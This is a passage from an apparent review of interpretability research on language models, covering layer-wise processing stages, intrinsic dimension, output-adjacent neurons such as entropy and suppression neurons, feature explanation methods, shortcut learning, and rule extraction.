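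The rise and return also match an influential description of how language models work. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted individual layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models and swapped neighbouring ones. The models still made 72% to 95% of their original predictions. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined the models, but changes to the middle layers did surprisingly little damage. Swapping the last two layers also severely damaged Pythia, but not GPT-2.

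This result is hard to reconcile with a strict hierarchy, in which every layer depends on the finished concepts of the one before. In that case, swapping two middle layers should do much more damage. The residual stream helps explain why it doesn't, since each layer can read what all the earlier ones have added. Abstraction in the middle layers therefore probably builds up gradually rather than in a fixed sequence of steps.

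Based on these and other experiments, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages:

| Stage | What happens | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | The model joins tokens into words and names | The first layer is essential, and early attention concentrates on the previous five tokens |
| Feature engineering | The model builds features from the context | Probes for properties such as place and time improve, but predictions of the next token barely do |
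| Prediction ensembling | The model turns features into candidates for the next token | From about halfway, more neurons promote particular tokens, and predictions approach the final ones |
| Residual sharpening | The model adjusts the final probabilities | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

To measure how predictions develop, they used the "logit lens", which applies the model's final weighted sums to the residual stream after each layer, as if that layer were the last. In the feature engineering stage, the model is evidently computing something that is not yet a prediction.

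Lad and colleagues say that features become more abstract during this stage, moving from syntax to meaning. They base this on earlier research, because their own experiments measured predictions and the roles of components, not abstraction. They also warn that the stages overlap and that averaging over many tokens can hide what happens to particular kinds of token. Their largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

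Later research has supported detokenization in particular. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) concluded that joining tokens into words is a core process in language models. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced this process in Llama2-7B by copying activations from one run of the model into another to see which components mattered. For English, they located it in layer 1. Attention carries information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece, and the MLP block then combines this with the last piece's own vector. They also trained a probe to predict from early activations whether the join had succeeded, with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.97. At least in this model, tokens are joined into words far too early for this step to account for all the abstraction researchers find in the middle layers.

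The other stages seem to depend more on the type of network. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) also found signs of stages in transformers that make predictions from tables of data, but they were spread differently over the layers. These models also rely less on their first transformer layer, because a separate encoder has already produced strong features. It seems too strong to call the four stages "universal", as Lad and colleagues did, outside ordinary language models.

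*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) examined models that run the same layers several times and compared them with a newer account by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues. In that account, a model first mixes information between tokens, then compresses it, then refines its prediction. During compression, a few extremely large activations sharply reduce the entropy of the residual stream, so its activity varies in fewer ways. The looped models refined their predictions over repeated passes but did not consistently show compression. A network can apparently work towards a prediction without this compression, which is a reason to be careful about treating compression as a sign of abstraction.

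### Does abstraction add dimensions or remove them?

Two papers from 2026 report that abstraction is concentrated in the middle layers. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, associate it with a peak in intrinsic dimension, while Zhang and colleagues associate it with a dip.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which nearby points can differ. A layer's activity may consist of thousands of numbers, but if the points all lie along a curve, their intrinsic dimension is 1. Researchers can estimate it from distances between neighbours. In *d* dimensions, the number of points within a distance *r* grows roughly as $r^d$, so reaching twice as many neighbours requires going $2^{1/d}$ times as far. That is twice as far on a line, 1.41 times as far on a surface and only 1.07 times as far in ten dimensions. Zhang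 and colleagues used a formula based on the same idea:

$$\hat d = \frac{1}{\operatorname{mean}_{i,j}\,\ln\big(r_k(i)/r_j(i)\big)}$$

where $r_j(i)$ is the distance from point *i* to its *j*th nearest neighbour and *k* is 20. The mean covers every point and each of its 19 nearest neighbours. If the distances to successive neighbours are nearly equal, the logarithms are small and the estimated dimension is high.

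The two studies differed in almost every other respect:

| | Cheng and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension in the middle layers | Peak | Dip |
| Language models | OPT and Pythia | Mainly Qwen3-8B |
| Text | 10,000 random 20-word passages | Answers to 50 school maths problems |
| Points from each text | 1 | Up to 30 |
| Estimator | GRIDE, which compares the distances to a point's *k*th and 2*k*th neighbours | The formula above |
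| Neighbourhood size | *k* from 16 to 128, depending on the model | *k* = 20 |

Cheng and colleagues connect their peak to abstraction. Linear probes for sentence meaning did best near it, while probes for surface properties showed no such relationship. In Pythia-6.9B, the peak developed during training and settled at layer 13 of 32, so it isn't just a result of the architecture.

They also used each layer's activity to predict brain recordings from people listening to podcasts. The layers that predicted the recordings best were 40% to 70% of the way through the language models and usually close to the peak in dimension. The last layer, by contrast, was always the best at predicting the next word.

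The estimators are unlikely to explain the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues note that GRIDE's results correlate highly with those of the method Zhang and colleagues used. Halving or doubling *k* moved Cheng and colleagues' peak by at most four layers.

The choice of text is a better explanation. Suppose an early layer represents 10 surface properties of a text, and a middle layer drops five of them and adds 15 properties related to meaning. Across random passages, all these properties might vary, so the dimension would rise from 10 to 20. Answers to school maths problems are much more alike. If only two of the 15 new properties vary among them, the dimension falls from 10 to 7, even though the layer performs the same computation.

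Zhang and colleagues' sampling could also produce a dip. Each point has up to 29 others from the same answer, and the formula uses only the 20 nearest neighbours. If a middle layer mainly represents which problem the model is solving, most of those neighbours could come from one answer. The estimate would then describe the steps of a single solution rather than the full range of the layer's activity. In the outer layers, the neighbours may more often be the same word in different answers. The sample also contained at most 1,500 points, and estimates from small samples tend to be too low when the true dimension is high, which could hide a peak.

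Both measurements can therefore be correct, but neither a high nor a low dimension reliably indicates abstraction by itself. Cheng and colleagues increased the dimension of random features that contained no information about language. Predictions of brain activity from these features stopped improving at a correlation of about 0.04, while layers from trained models achieved more than 0.1 with a lower dimension. Cheng and colleagues similarly conclude that high dimension is a by-product of learning rich features, not the reason those features work.

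Nobody can yet rule out a real difference between the models, because the two studies tested different ones. A better comparison would apply both estimators to both kinds of text in the same model, with only one point from each maths answer. For now, the probes are stronger evidence than the dimension estimates. One study probed for sentence meaning and the other for rules, and both kinds of probe did best in the middle layers. Contextual reach, as measured by Feature Nonlocality, also levels off around the middle of Gemma-2-2B.

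## What do the neurons next to a language model's output do?

The neurons in a language model's last layers mostly raise or lower the scores of particular words. A few change how confident the prediction is without favouring any word. Researchers can calculate much of this from a neuron's weights alone, because few or no other layers separate the neuron from the output. Finding out why the neuron was active is harder.

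### How a late neuron changes the logits

A neuron adds its activation *a* times a fixed vector *w* to the residual stream. If we ignore the final rescaling for now, it therefore changes the logit of token *t*, whose output weights are $U_t$, by

$$\Delta\text{logit}_t = a\,(U_t \cdot w)$$

Suppose the stream has three entries, currently (1, 2, 0), and the vocabulary has three tokens. A neuron with the vector (0.5, −0.5, 0) and an activation of 2 adds (1, −1, 0), so the stream becomes (2, 1, 0).

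| Token | Output weights | Logit before | Neuron's push | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "review" | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | +2 | 4 | 24% | 73% |
| "book" | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 67% | 27% |
| "the" | (−1, 1, 0) | 1 | −2 | −1 | 9% | 0.5% |

The neuron has changed the model's top prediction from "book" to "review". Its activation sets the size of the pushes, but their proportions (2 to 0 to −2) are the same in every context because *w* and the output weights are fixed.

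A neuron in the last MLP block has no later layers to act through, so this is its whole effect apart from the rescaling.

### Neurons that raise or lower particular words

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, calculated these pushes for every neuron in five GPT-2 Medium models, each trained from a different random start. They found three recurring patterns in how a neuron's pushes were distributed over the vocabulary.

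| Type of neuron | Effect on the vocabulary | How to detect it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Raises a small set of related tokens | A few extreme pushes, mostly upwards | Numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years |
| Suppression | Lowers a small set of related tokens | A few extreme pushes, mostly downwards | Tokens that contain an opening bracket |
| Partition | Raises one large group and lowers the rest | Large pushes on most tokens | Raises tokens that begin with a space |

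Prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the network, until suppression neurons abruptly outnumbered them at the very end. Five Pythia models showed largely the same pattern. Lad and colleagues later found it in 11 models and used it as part of the evidence for the last two of their four stages. Prediction neurons were most common about 85% of the way through. The proportions varied a lot between model families. In Microsoft's Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer could be prediction neurons and 25% suppression neurons, at least five times the density in GPT-2.

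Gurnee and colleagues found, surprisingly, that a suppression neuron that makes years less likely is much more active when the next token is a year. Their explanation is that it fires when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that the model combines many neurons, some making a year more likely and others less likely, into one estimate.

Lad and colleagues tested this idea of combined influence on words ending in "-ing". They took 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL and trained linear probes to tell from their activations whether the next token would be "ing". Every probe that used a group of the best neurons did better than a probe on any single one, which suggests that even for a suffix, one neuron held less of the relevant information than several together. Some groups also did better than the model's own predictions, though the researchers had trained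 the probes specifically for this task.

Most of these results come from older models with simple nonlinearities. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) examines 12 newer models with gated neurons, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. It compares the direction each neuron reads from the stream with the direction it writes. A neuron strengthens what it detects if the two directions are similar, and removes what it detects if they are opposite.

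In all 12 models, the typical neuron leaned towards strengthening what it detects in the early and middle layers and towards removing it in the last ones. This fits the late rise of suppression neurons. In GPT-2, however, neurons that remove what they detect are mostly in earlier layers, so results from older models don't automatically carry over. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the late neurons remove information that isn't needed to predict the next token, but they had not yet tested this by ablation.

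When a gated neuron's activation is negative, its effects on the output all reverse. In OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers, one late neuron promotes "when" if its activation is negative and suppresses it if the activation is positive. Calling it "the 'when' neuron" would therefore not fully describe even its output. Gerstner and Schütze chose this example from neurons with unusually clear effects on particular words, so many other late neurons are probably harder to describe.

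### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Gurnee and colleagues also noticed a neuron in GPT-2 Medium's last layer that had very large output weights but almost no direct effect on any logit. Training penalises large weights, so if the neuron did nothing, its weights should have shrunk. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how such neurons affect the output. They are called entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the prediction, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over different tokens.

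In the three-token example, no token's output weights use the third entry of the stream. Suppose an entropy neuron adds 3.87 to that entry, which makes the stream (2, 1, 3.87). This doesn't change any logit directly, but it doubles the stream's length. The final rescaling divides the stream by its length, which halves every logit, from 4, 3 and −1 to 2, 1.5 and −0.5. The probability of "Review" falls from 73% to 59%, while the other two rise from 27% to 36% and from 0.5% to 5%. "Review" is still the most likely token.

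GPT-2 Small's stream has 768 entries, and about 12 directions in it have almost no direct effect on the logits. Stolfo and colleagues found that the entropy neurons write almost entirely to these directions. To test whether these neurons act through the rescaling, they fixed neurons at their average activation and measured the change in loss over 25,600 tokens, both with the rescaling free to vary and with it held constant. Holding it constant removed a substantial part of the effect for six entropy neurons, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. They also found entropy neurons in six other models, the largest being Llama 2 7B. Methods that measure only a neuron's direct effect on the logits can easily miss entropy neurons.

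One of these neurons matters most when text repeats. The researchers gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each followed by an exact copy, and the model became much more confident during the copy. When they kept the neuron's activation from rising above its average for the original passage, entropy during the copy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence. On ordinary text, this limit slightly increased the loss when the model was right but prevented very large losses when it was confidently wrong.

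Stolfo and colleagues found another kind of confidence neuron, the token-frequency neuron, in the last layer of Pythia 410M. These neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how often the token occurs in the training data. This moves the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies, which are a sensible guess when the context gives little help. The model tends to predict common tokens too often, so the neuron they studied most closely moved predictions towards these frequencies by making common tokens less likely.

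Several papers follow up this work. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) reports that a small group of neurons has an unusually large effect on the loss for rare words, with some raising their probability and others lowering it. According to *Distributed Specialization* (2025), such neurons are scattered but tend to activate in coordinated patterns. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after the extra training that turns them into assistants and is known to change their confidence. The entropy neurons were largely the same, with very similar weights, so the paper concludes that these neurons can't explain the change in confidence. The comparison doesn't show whether training changes when they become active.

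None of these confidence neurons stands for a concept. An explainer model given the texts that most activate the GPT-2 neuron might reasonably label it "repeated passages", but a reader could not tell from that label that the neuron makes GPT-2 less certain.

### Explanations of the input and of the output

Like neuron A in the spam filter, a late neuron can have one explanation based on its input and another based on its output. For a suppression neuron, the two can seem contradictory even when both are correct, as with "active before years" and "makes years less likely".

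Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared the two kinds of explanation in several models. In one example, a feature is active in texts about bidding and competition and promotes tokens that are forms of "war". Neither description is enough by itself, but together they suggest a feature for phrases such as "bidding war" and "culture war".

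The researchers tested each explanation in two ways. For the input test, a language model used the explanation to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The explanation passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, they steered the feature while the model continued open-ended phrases such as "I think that". They did the same with two random features, and a judge model chose which of the three sets of texts matched the explanation. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

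The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed, for SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B and for individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Basis of the explanation | Gemma features, input test | Gemma features, output test | Llama neurons, input test | Llama neurons, output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts that activate the unit most | 56.6 | 49.2 | 85.6 | 36.9 |
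| Tokens that the unit's direction favours or disfavours most | 50.1 | 56.5 | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| Tokens whose logits change most under steering | 44.7 | 54.9 | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| All three, with the explanations joined together | 57.7 | 66.9 | 84.9 | 44.6 |
| All three, with one explanation written from all the data | 66.6 | 64.9 | 86.2 | 41.8 |

Combining the methods raised the best score for the Gemma features by about ten points on each test. Allowing for the margin of error, the combined explanations for the Llama neurons did no better than the best single method on either test, but one combined explanation could do well on both.

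Using explanations based on activating text, the usual kind, the judge scored 36.9% at identifying a neuron's effect, barely better than guessing. This is partly because single neurons are hard to steer. Even the best method scored only 45.8%. Explanations from activating text did better for SAE features in the residual stream of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 71.8% on the output test, about as well as the best single output-based method.

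Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The input-based and output-based descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for 13% they had no clear connection. For the remaining 23%, the promoted tokens suggested a broader concept than the activating texts did. How abstract a feature seems can therefore depend on whether the explanation describes the texts that activate it or the tokens it promotes.

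### Why do output scores fall near the output?

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) applied the same two tests at different depths. The researchers trained a language model to explain a feature from its direction alone. They generated several explanations for each feature, had another model write texts to match each one, and rewarded the explanations whose texts activated the feature most strongly.

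In Gemma-2-9B, both scores were highest 30% of the way through the network and dipped at 50%. They then diverged, and at 90% depth the input score was above 80% while the output score was the lowest of the five depths tested. He and colleagues conclude that it becomes harder to describe how a feature influences the final prediction.

A likely reason for the low score is that training never rewarded the explainer for naming the token a feature promotes. Liu and Deng found that many late features align closely with output tokens, so naming the token should be enough to describe such a feature's effect. But the explainer learned first from explanations based on activating text and then from activation scores. In the middle of a network, a feature's trigger and effect may often concern the same subject, so describing one also describes the other. Late features are more likely to respond to one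 thing and promote another, as when "come and" leads to "go".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues provide some support for this reading. When they based explanations on the tokens that a feature's direction favours, output scores were poor in early layers and improved with depth, so the effects of late features are not inherently hard to put into words.

The output test may also be part of the problem, because the judge checks a few short continuations for a recognisable theme. A feature that promotes "the" or lowers the model's confidence may not produce one. Researchers could separate these possibilities by scoring token-based explanations of the same late features in Gemma-2-9B.

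Explanations of late features can also describe the input too broadly to predict when the feature will be active. One feature in layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers had a published description that mentioned coding syntax and web development. A text written to match that description did not activate the feature at all. The explainer from He and colleagues gave a description that sounded less abstract, the core library of the programming language Dart, and a text matching it activated the feature strongly.

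### Removing single-word features at different depths

Liu and Deng's ablation experiment showed that token-aligned features affect the tokens they point to. Cho, Wu and colleagues (July 2026) reported a similar test through the full depth of five models in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They removed features whose directions closely matched one token's vector, and compared the change in that token's logit with the change from removing a random feature of similar strength.

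In 178 of the 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer that the researchers tested, removing single-token features lowered the token's logit significantly more than removing the comparison features. Some effect was inevitable here too, because of how they chose the features. But when they compared the single-token features with others that were equally well aligned with a token, the difference was still significant in eight of nine cases.

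The kind of damage depended on depth. These are the average changes in the token's logit for two sets of SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B:

| SAEs | First quarter of layers | Last quarter of layers |
|---|---|---|
| GemmaScope | −0.020 | −0.262 |
| BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 |

A logit change of −0.262 lowers a token's odds against any other token by about 23%, compared with 2% for a change of −0.020. Units far from the output can still affect it strongly. Early removals had little direct effect on the token's logit but disrupted the layers that followed 4 to 16 times as much across the Gemma models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) similarly reports that, among neurons that behave alike in separately trained models, those in the first layer have a disproportionate effect on the output.

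Removing a feature usually made little difference to the token's rank among the model's candidates, so "causally necessary" is too strong a description of these results. With the SAEs for two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, in 96% to 98% of cases the rank immediately after removal was at most about twice what it had been. The figure was 62% to 71% for GemmaScope on two Gemma 2 models. Cho and colleagues also found that results differed between SAEs trained on the same model, so part of a feature's apparent importance comes from how researchers trained the SAE.

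### The same word for different reasons

A neuron can promote the same word for several reasons. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) studied "next-token neurons", whose output vectors closely match the vector for a single token. In the 36-layer GPT-2 Large, the best-matching neuron for a token was usually in a late layer. The researchers therefore took the 40 strongest matches from each of the last five layers and looked for the attention heads that activated them.

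For each neuron, researchers found the 20 passages that activated it most, then multiplied each attention head's output by the neuron's input weights to estimate the head's contribution. One neuron in layer 31 promotes "number". One head helps to activate it in phrases about rankings, such as "debuted at number one", and another in phrases about identification, such as "passport number". If the activation is the same in both cases, so is the neuron's effect on the logits. Someone who saw only the neuron's activation could tell that it was promoting "number", but not which kind of phrase had caused it.

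These contexts are often hard to describe in words. Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 explain when each head was active and then predict its activity on new passages. The average score was only 0.575, where 0.5 is chance, although the method worked well for some heads.

An input-based explanation of a late neuron can give part of the reason for a model's prediction. One of Gerstner and Schütze's OLMo neurons promotes "these" when the residual stream already points towards words such as "today" or "nowadays" but not yet towards "these". This makes sense because "these days" has a similar meaning. The explanation accounts for the choice of "these" over "today", but the reason the model expected a reference to the present lies in earlier layers.

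## When could one output-adjacent unit stand for the whole decision?

An output score reports a network's decision by definition, since the decision is whichever output scores highest. The reasons are a separate matter. A bank can truthfully tell an applicant that it has refused a loan without mentioning the missed payments that led to the refusal, and a unit next to the output can be just as accurate and just as uninformative. One unit could stand for the whole decision, reasons included, only if four conditions held:

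- The unit screens off the output, meaning that once we know its value, nothing else in the network makes a difference to the decision.
- Its explanation is right over its whole range of values, and on unusual inputs as well as typical ones.
- Its value shows which reasons were at work.
- The network makes the decision in a single pass.

Requiring a single pass rules out many ordinary uses of language models. A language model runs once for every token it writes, and may write hundreds of tokens of reasoning before answering. Suppose it writes "the income is too low for this loan" and, 40 tokens later, "refused". A neuron that promotes "refused" at that point may be responding only to the earlier sentence. An explanation of the neuron could then be correct for that pass but leave out why the model judged the income too low.

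### A loan decision with two possible reasons

Even in a single pass, a unit can settle the decision without recording the reasons. Suppose a network refuses a loan if the applicant has missed payments (flag A), a low income (flag B) or both. Each flag is 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise 0, independently of the other. The last two columns show two units that could sit next to the output:

| Flag A | Flag B | Decision | A + B | A + 2B |
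|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Approve | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Refuse | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Refuse | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Refuse | 2 | 3 |

The four combinations of flags are equally likely, so together the flags hold 2 bits of information. The network refuses three times in four, so the decision holds only

$$H = -\tfrac{3}{4}\log_2\tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2\tfrac{1}{4} \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

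The unit that computes A + B keeps 1.5 of the 2 bits, because it has the same value for an applicant with only missed payments as for one with only a low income. The unit that computes A + 2B keeps both bits, because it has a different value for every combination.

Either unit's value determines the decision, since the network refuses whenever that value is above 0. A unit that computes only the yes-or-no decision also determines it, so a unit can be sufficient for the output without encoding the reasons for it.

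A short explanation hides the difference between these units. If the explanation is "active when the loan should be refused", a simulator would predict 1 for every refusal and 0 for every approval. These predictions give an explanation score of 0.82 for A + B and 0.77 for A + 2B. Few of GPT-2 XL's neurons scored that well, so the explanation would count as unusually good for either unit, but it doesn't show which flag led to a refusal.

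The difficulty is reading the number, not fitting the information into it. A unit could combine 20 flags in the same way, by adding A, 2B, 4C and so on, and its value would range from 0 to about a million. But a person would need a key to the code to read that value, and no short phrase such as "refuse" could replace the key.

The output layer also makes such a code awkward, because an output score is a weighted sum, so a larger value from the unit has to move the score further. If the logit for refusal is 4(A + 2B) − 2, the probability of refusal is 88% for missed payments alone and 99.8% for a low income alone. The unit can distinguish the two reasons only by treating one as stronger evidence than the other. Neural collapse also works against the code, since it tends to erase differences between training examples of the same class.

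Even a perfect record of the flags doesn't fully establish what caused the decision. If the value is 3, both flags are present, and the application would still be refused if only one were removed. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs to be told about both.

A unit can also encode facts that don't affect the decision. Suppose it computes A + 2B + 0.1C, where C shows whether the person applied online, and the network refuses when the value is above 0.5. Anyone can read C from the value, but C never changes the decision. For this kind of reason, the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) separates six levels of claim about a feature. The weakest is that a layer encodes the feature. Two much stronger claims are that changing the feature changes behaviour through the proposed route, and that the explanation correctly predicts the results of new interventions.

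### Why a transformer's last neurons usually fail to screen off the output

In the loan example, the decision depends on one unit. In a transformer, it also depends on what every earlier layer has added to the residual stream. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) describes the recall of facts, for example, as redundant and distributed. If we ignore the final rescaling, the lead of token *t* over token *s* is

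$$\text{logit}_t - \text{logit}_s = a\,(U_t - U_s)\cdot w + \text{everything else}$$

where the first term is the push from one last-layer neuron.

Suppose "refused" leads "approved" by 6.0 logits, and one neuron contributes 0.9 logits of that lead. Setting the neuron to zero reduces the lead to 5.1. The odds of "refused" over "approved" fall from about 400 to 1 to about 160 to 1, and the model still chooses "refused".

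Now suppose the neuron again contributes 0.9 but everything else contributes −5.1. The model chooses "approved" by 4.2 logits. The neuron has the same value in both cases but the decisions are opposite, so its value can't stand for the whole decision. For that, it would have to determine which token the model chooses regardless of what the rest of the stream contains. We can only learn how often real neurons come close to this by measuring them.

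Ablating one neuron at a time can miss neurons that affect the decision. If two neurons each add 4.0 to a token's lead and everything else subtracts 3.0, the lead is 5.0. Removing either neuron leaves a lead of 1.0, so the decision stays the same, but removing both reverses it. A test for screening off has to hold the unit at its value and change everything else instead.

### Explanations that fail outside the usual inputs

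Most methods explain a unit from its strongest activations, which may account for little of what it does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this on ResNet-50 by setting one neuron at a time to zero and measuring the change in accuracy and loss on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They then calculated how much of a neuron's total impact came from the images that activated it most:

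| Images included | Share of impact, all layers | Share of impact, last group of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 10% | 31% | 39% |
| Top 50% | 77% | 85% |

One neuron in the last group responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. An explanation based only on the images that activate it most would cover just the snow. Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts instead. One of these explanations begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. When activations simulated from such explanations replaced a neuron's real ones, ablation scores were more than three times as high as with existing methods.

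These results seem to conflict with the Goodfire experiment on Qwen3.6, where removing the weakest neuron activations raised the loss only slightly, but the two experiments used different measures. Oikarinen and Weng added up the size of every change, so a small improvement on one image and a small deterioration on another both count, while in an average loss they cancel out. Weak activations may therefore affect the particular decision that someone wants to explain, even if they have little effect on the model's overall performance.

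Unusual inputs can reveal that an explanation was wrong from the start. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined an image classifier that was very good at recognising horses, using a method that works backwards from an output score and gives each pixel a share of it. For some horse pictures, most of the score came from the lower left corner, which contained a small source tag. About a fifth of the horse images in the dataset had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed.

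When the researchers cut the tag out, the evidence for "horse" became much weaker. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". It had classified the original pictures correctly but for a bad reason, which no one could have detected from the "horse" score alone. The researchers sorted the pixel maps into groups and found that several features could raise the score, including a horse with its rider, the wooden hurdles of a riding course, and the tag.

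This classifier used an older statistical technique, while a deep network trained on the same images relied on the horse and rider. But that network had its own shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edges of their pictures. Such behaviour is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand questions but was actually reading the questioner's face, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts.

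In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) trained a small convolutional network on pictures of cats and dogs, after deliberately putting a red patch on most of the cat pictures and a blue patch on most of the dog pictures. The network was right 96.5% of the time on similar pictures and 54% of the time when the patches had random colours. They also grouped the network's activity in four of its later layers. One common pattern covered 4,578 pictures, of which 4,526 showed dogs and 4,576 had blue patches. The explanation "dog" would have seemed almost perfect when tested on ordinary examples, and only pictures with mismatched patches would have shown that "blue patch" was more accurate.

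### Building the last explanation out of earlier ones

If a late unit's own explanation leaves out the reasons, perhaps we could add them by substitution. We would explain the last unit in terms of the units that feed it, replace each of those with its own explanation, and continue until only the input remains. This works for the spam filter with three inputs. If *e*, *m* and *n* are the numbers of exclamation marks, mentions of money and uses of the recipient's name, its spam score is

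$$2\,\text{ReLU}(0.5e + m - 2n - 0.5) - \text{ReLU}(n - m)$$

The score rises for excitable mail that is about money and doesn't use the name, and falls when the mail mentions the name more often than money.

This is exact because nothing was lost at any step. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) state the general requirement that each explanation be detailed enough to reconstruct what its component computes, within some tolerance. Combining the parts then recovers the behaviour of the whole. A description can be true without meeting this standard. For example, "a mathematical function" correctly describes any neuron but isn't enough to rebuild one. They also warn that if we divide a network into the wrong parts, even a perfect description of each part may tell us little about the whole.

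The other difficulty is length. If every unit has ten inputs, the explanation of a unit in layer 5 refers to ten units in layer 4, which expand to 100 terms at layer 3 and 100,000 at the input. Many of these terms are repeats. If each layer below the top has only ten units, the whole calculation involves 41 units, and the 100,000 terms are the different routes through them. We could remove the repetition by naming each unit and listing its connections once, but the result would be a circuit diagram, which people hoped the last unit's explanation would make unnecessary.

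Researchers faced this problem long before language models could write explanations. In rule extraction, they try to turn a trained network into rules of the form "if these inputs are above these thresholds, choose this class". *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) describes two main approaches. The "pedagogical" approach, which Craven and Shavlik introduced in 1994, treats the network as a black box and learns rules from its outputs. The "decompositional" approach is very close to recursive substitution, since it extracts rules from the network's internal parts and merges them.

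*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) explains why the merging becomes unmanageable. Two earlier methods, DeepRED and REM-D, start with rules that predict the output from the last hidden layer. They then replace each condition in a rule with rules about the layer before. If a rule has three conditions and each has four possible replacements, covering every combination takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules. The same multiplication happens again at every layer.

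They tested the methods on an artificial task with ten input numbers between 0 and 1. The correct answer was 1 if exactly one of the first two numbers was above 0.5, and the other eight numbers were irrelevant. Four short rules describe the task exactly. The network had three hidden layers and was right 96.6% of the time.

| Method | Average number of rules | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
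| DeepRED (updated version) | 9,150 | 88.1% |
| REM-D | 3,337 | 88.2% |
| ECLAIRE, their new method | 87 | 91.4% |

The averages for the two older methods varied widely between runs. On a harder task, recognising 26 letters, each method produced more than 13,000 rules and agreed with the network about 4% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The researchers had to simplify the rules heavily for the methods to finish, so these results aren't a fair measure of what the methods could achieve with unlimited computing time.

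ECLAIRE does better by giving up recursive substitution. It learns rules that predict the output from each hidden layer, then replaces each rule's whole set of conditions with new rules about the input, without going through the layers in between. Rule counts therefore add instead of multiplying, and the final rules are easier to read, but they no longer show how one layer builds on another.

Progress on deeper networks has been limited. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) found that most of the methods it reviewed were meant for networks with at most three hidden layers. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) concluded that explaining deep features all the way back to the input is impractical, but that rules describe some individual layers well. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025)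 reported that fairly simple rules approximate some transformer features reasonably well, but that others are hard to describe concisely.

Ordinary language might do better, because a word such as "sarcasm" can replace thousands of threshold rules. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested this for a single layer. They replaced the MLP block in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M with a transcoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the block's output from its input. The transcoder had 32,768 units, of which 32 were active on each token. A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each unit. Llama 3 8B then used these explanations to predict the units' activations, and Paulo and Belrose put the predictions into the running model.

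Pythia predicted the next token about as badly as when the researchers set the transcoder's output to zero. Its loss rose to that of a version of Pythia trained on only 10–15% of the data. The transcoder alone, with its real activations, had already raised the loss to that of a version trained on about 25%. The researchers' rescaling of the predictions was also imperfect, and using a better reference distribution improved the result.

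The main cause was false alarms. A simulator that correctly identifies 99% of the inactive units still marks more than 300 of them as active, about ten times the true number of active units. The explanations correctly identified only about 80%, which means more than 6,000 false alarms per token before rescaling. An explanation can easily pass a test on a balanced set of examples and still be far too vague to replace the unit.

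Both the model and the simulator were small by current standards, so better explanations could well improve on this result. But a recursive explanation needs many such replacements in a row. If each layer's explanations preserved 90% of the decisions and the errors were independent, five layers would preserve only about 59%.

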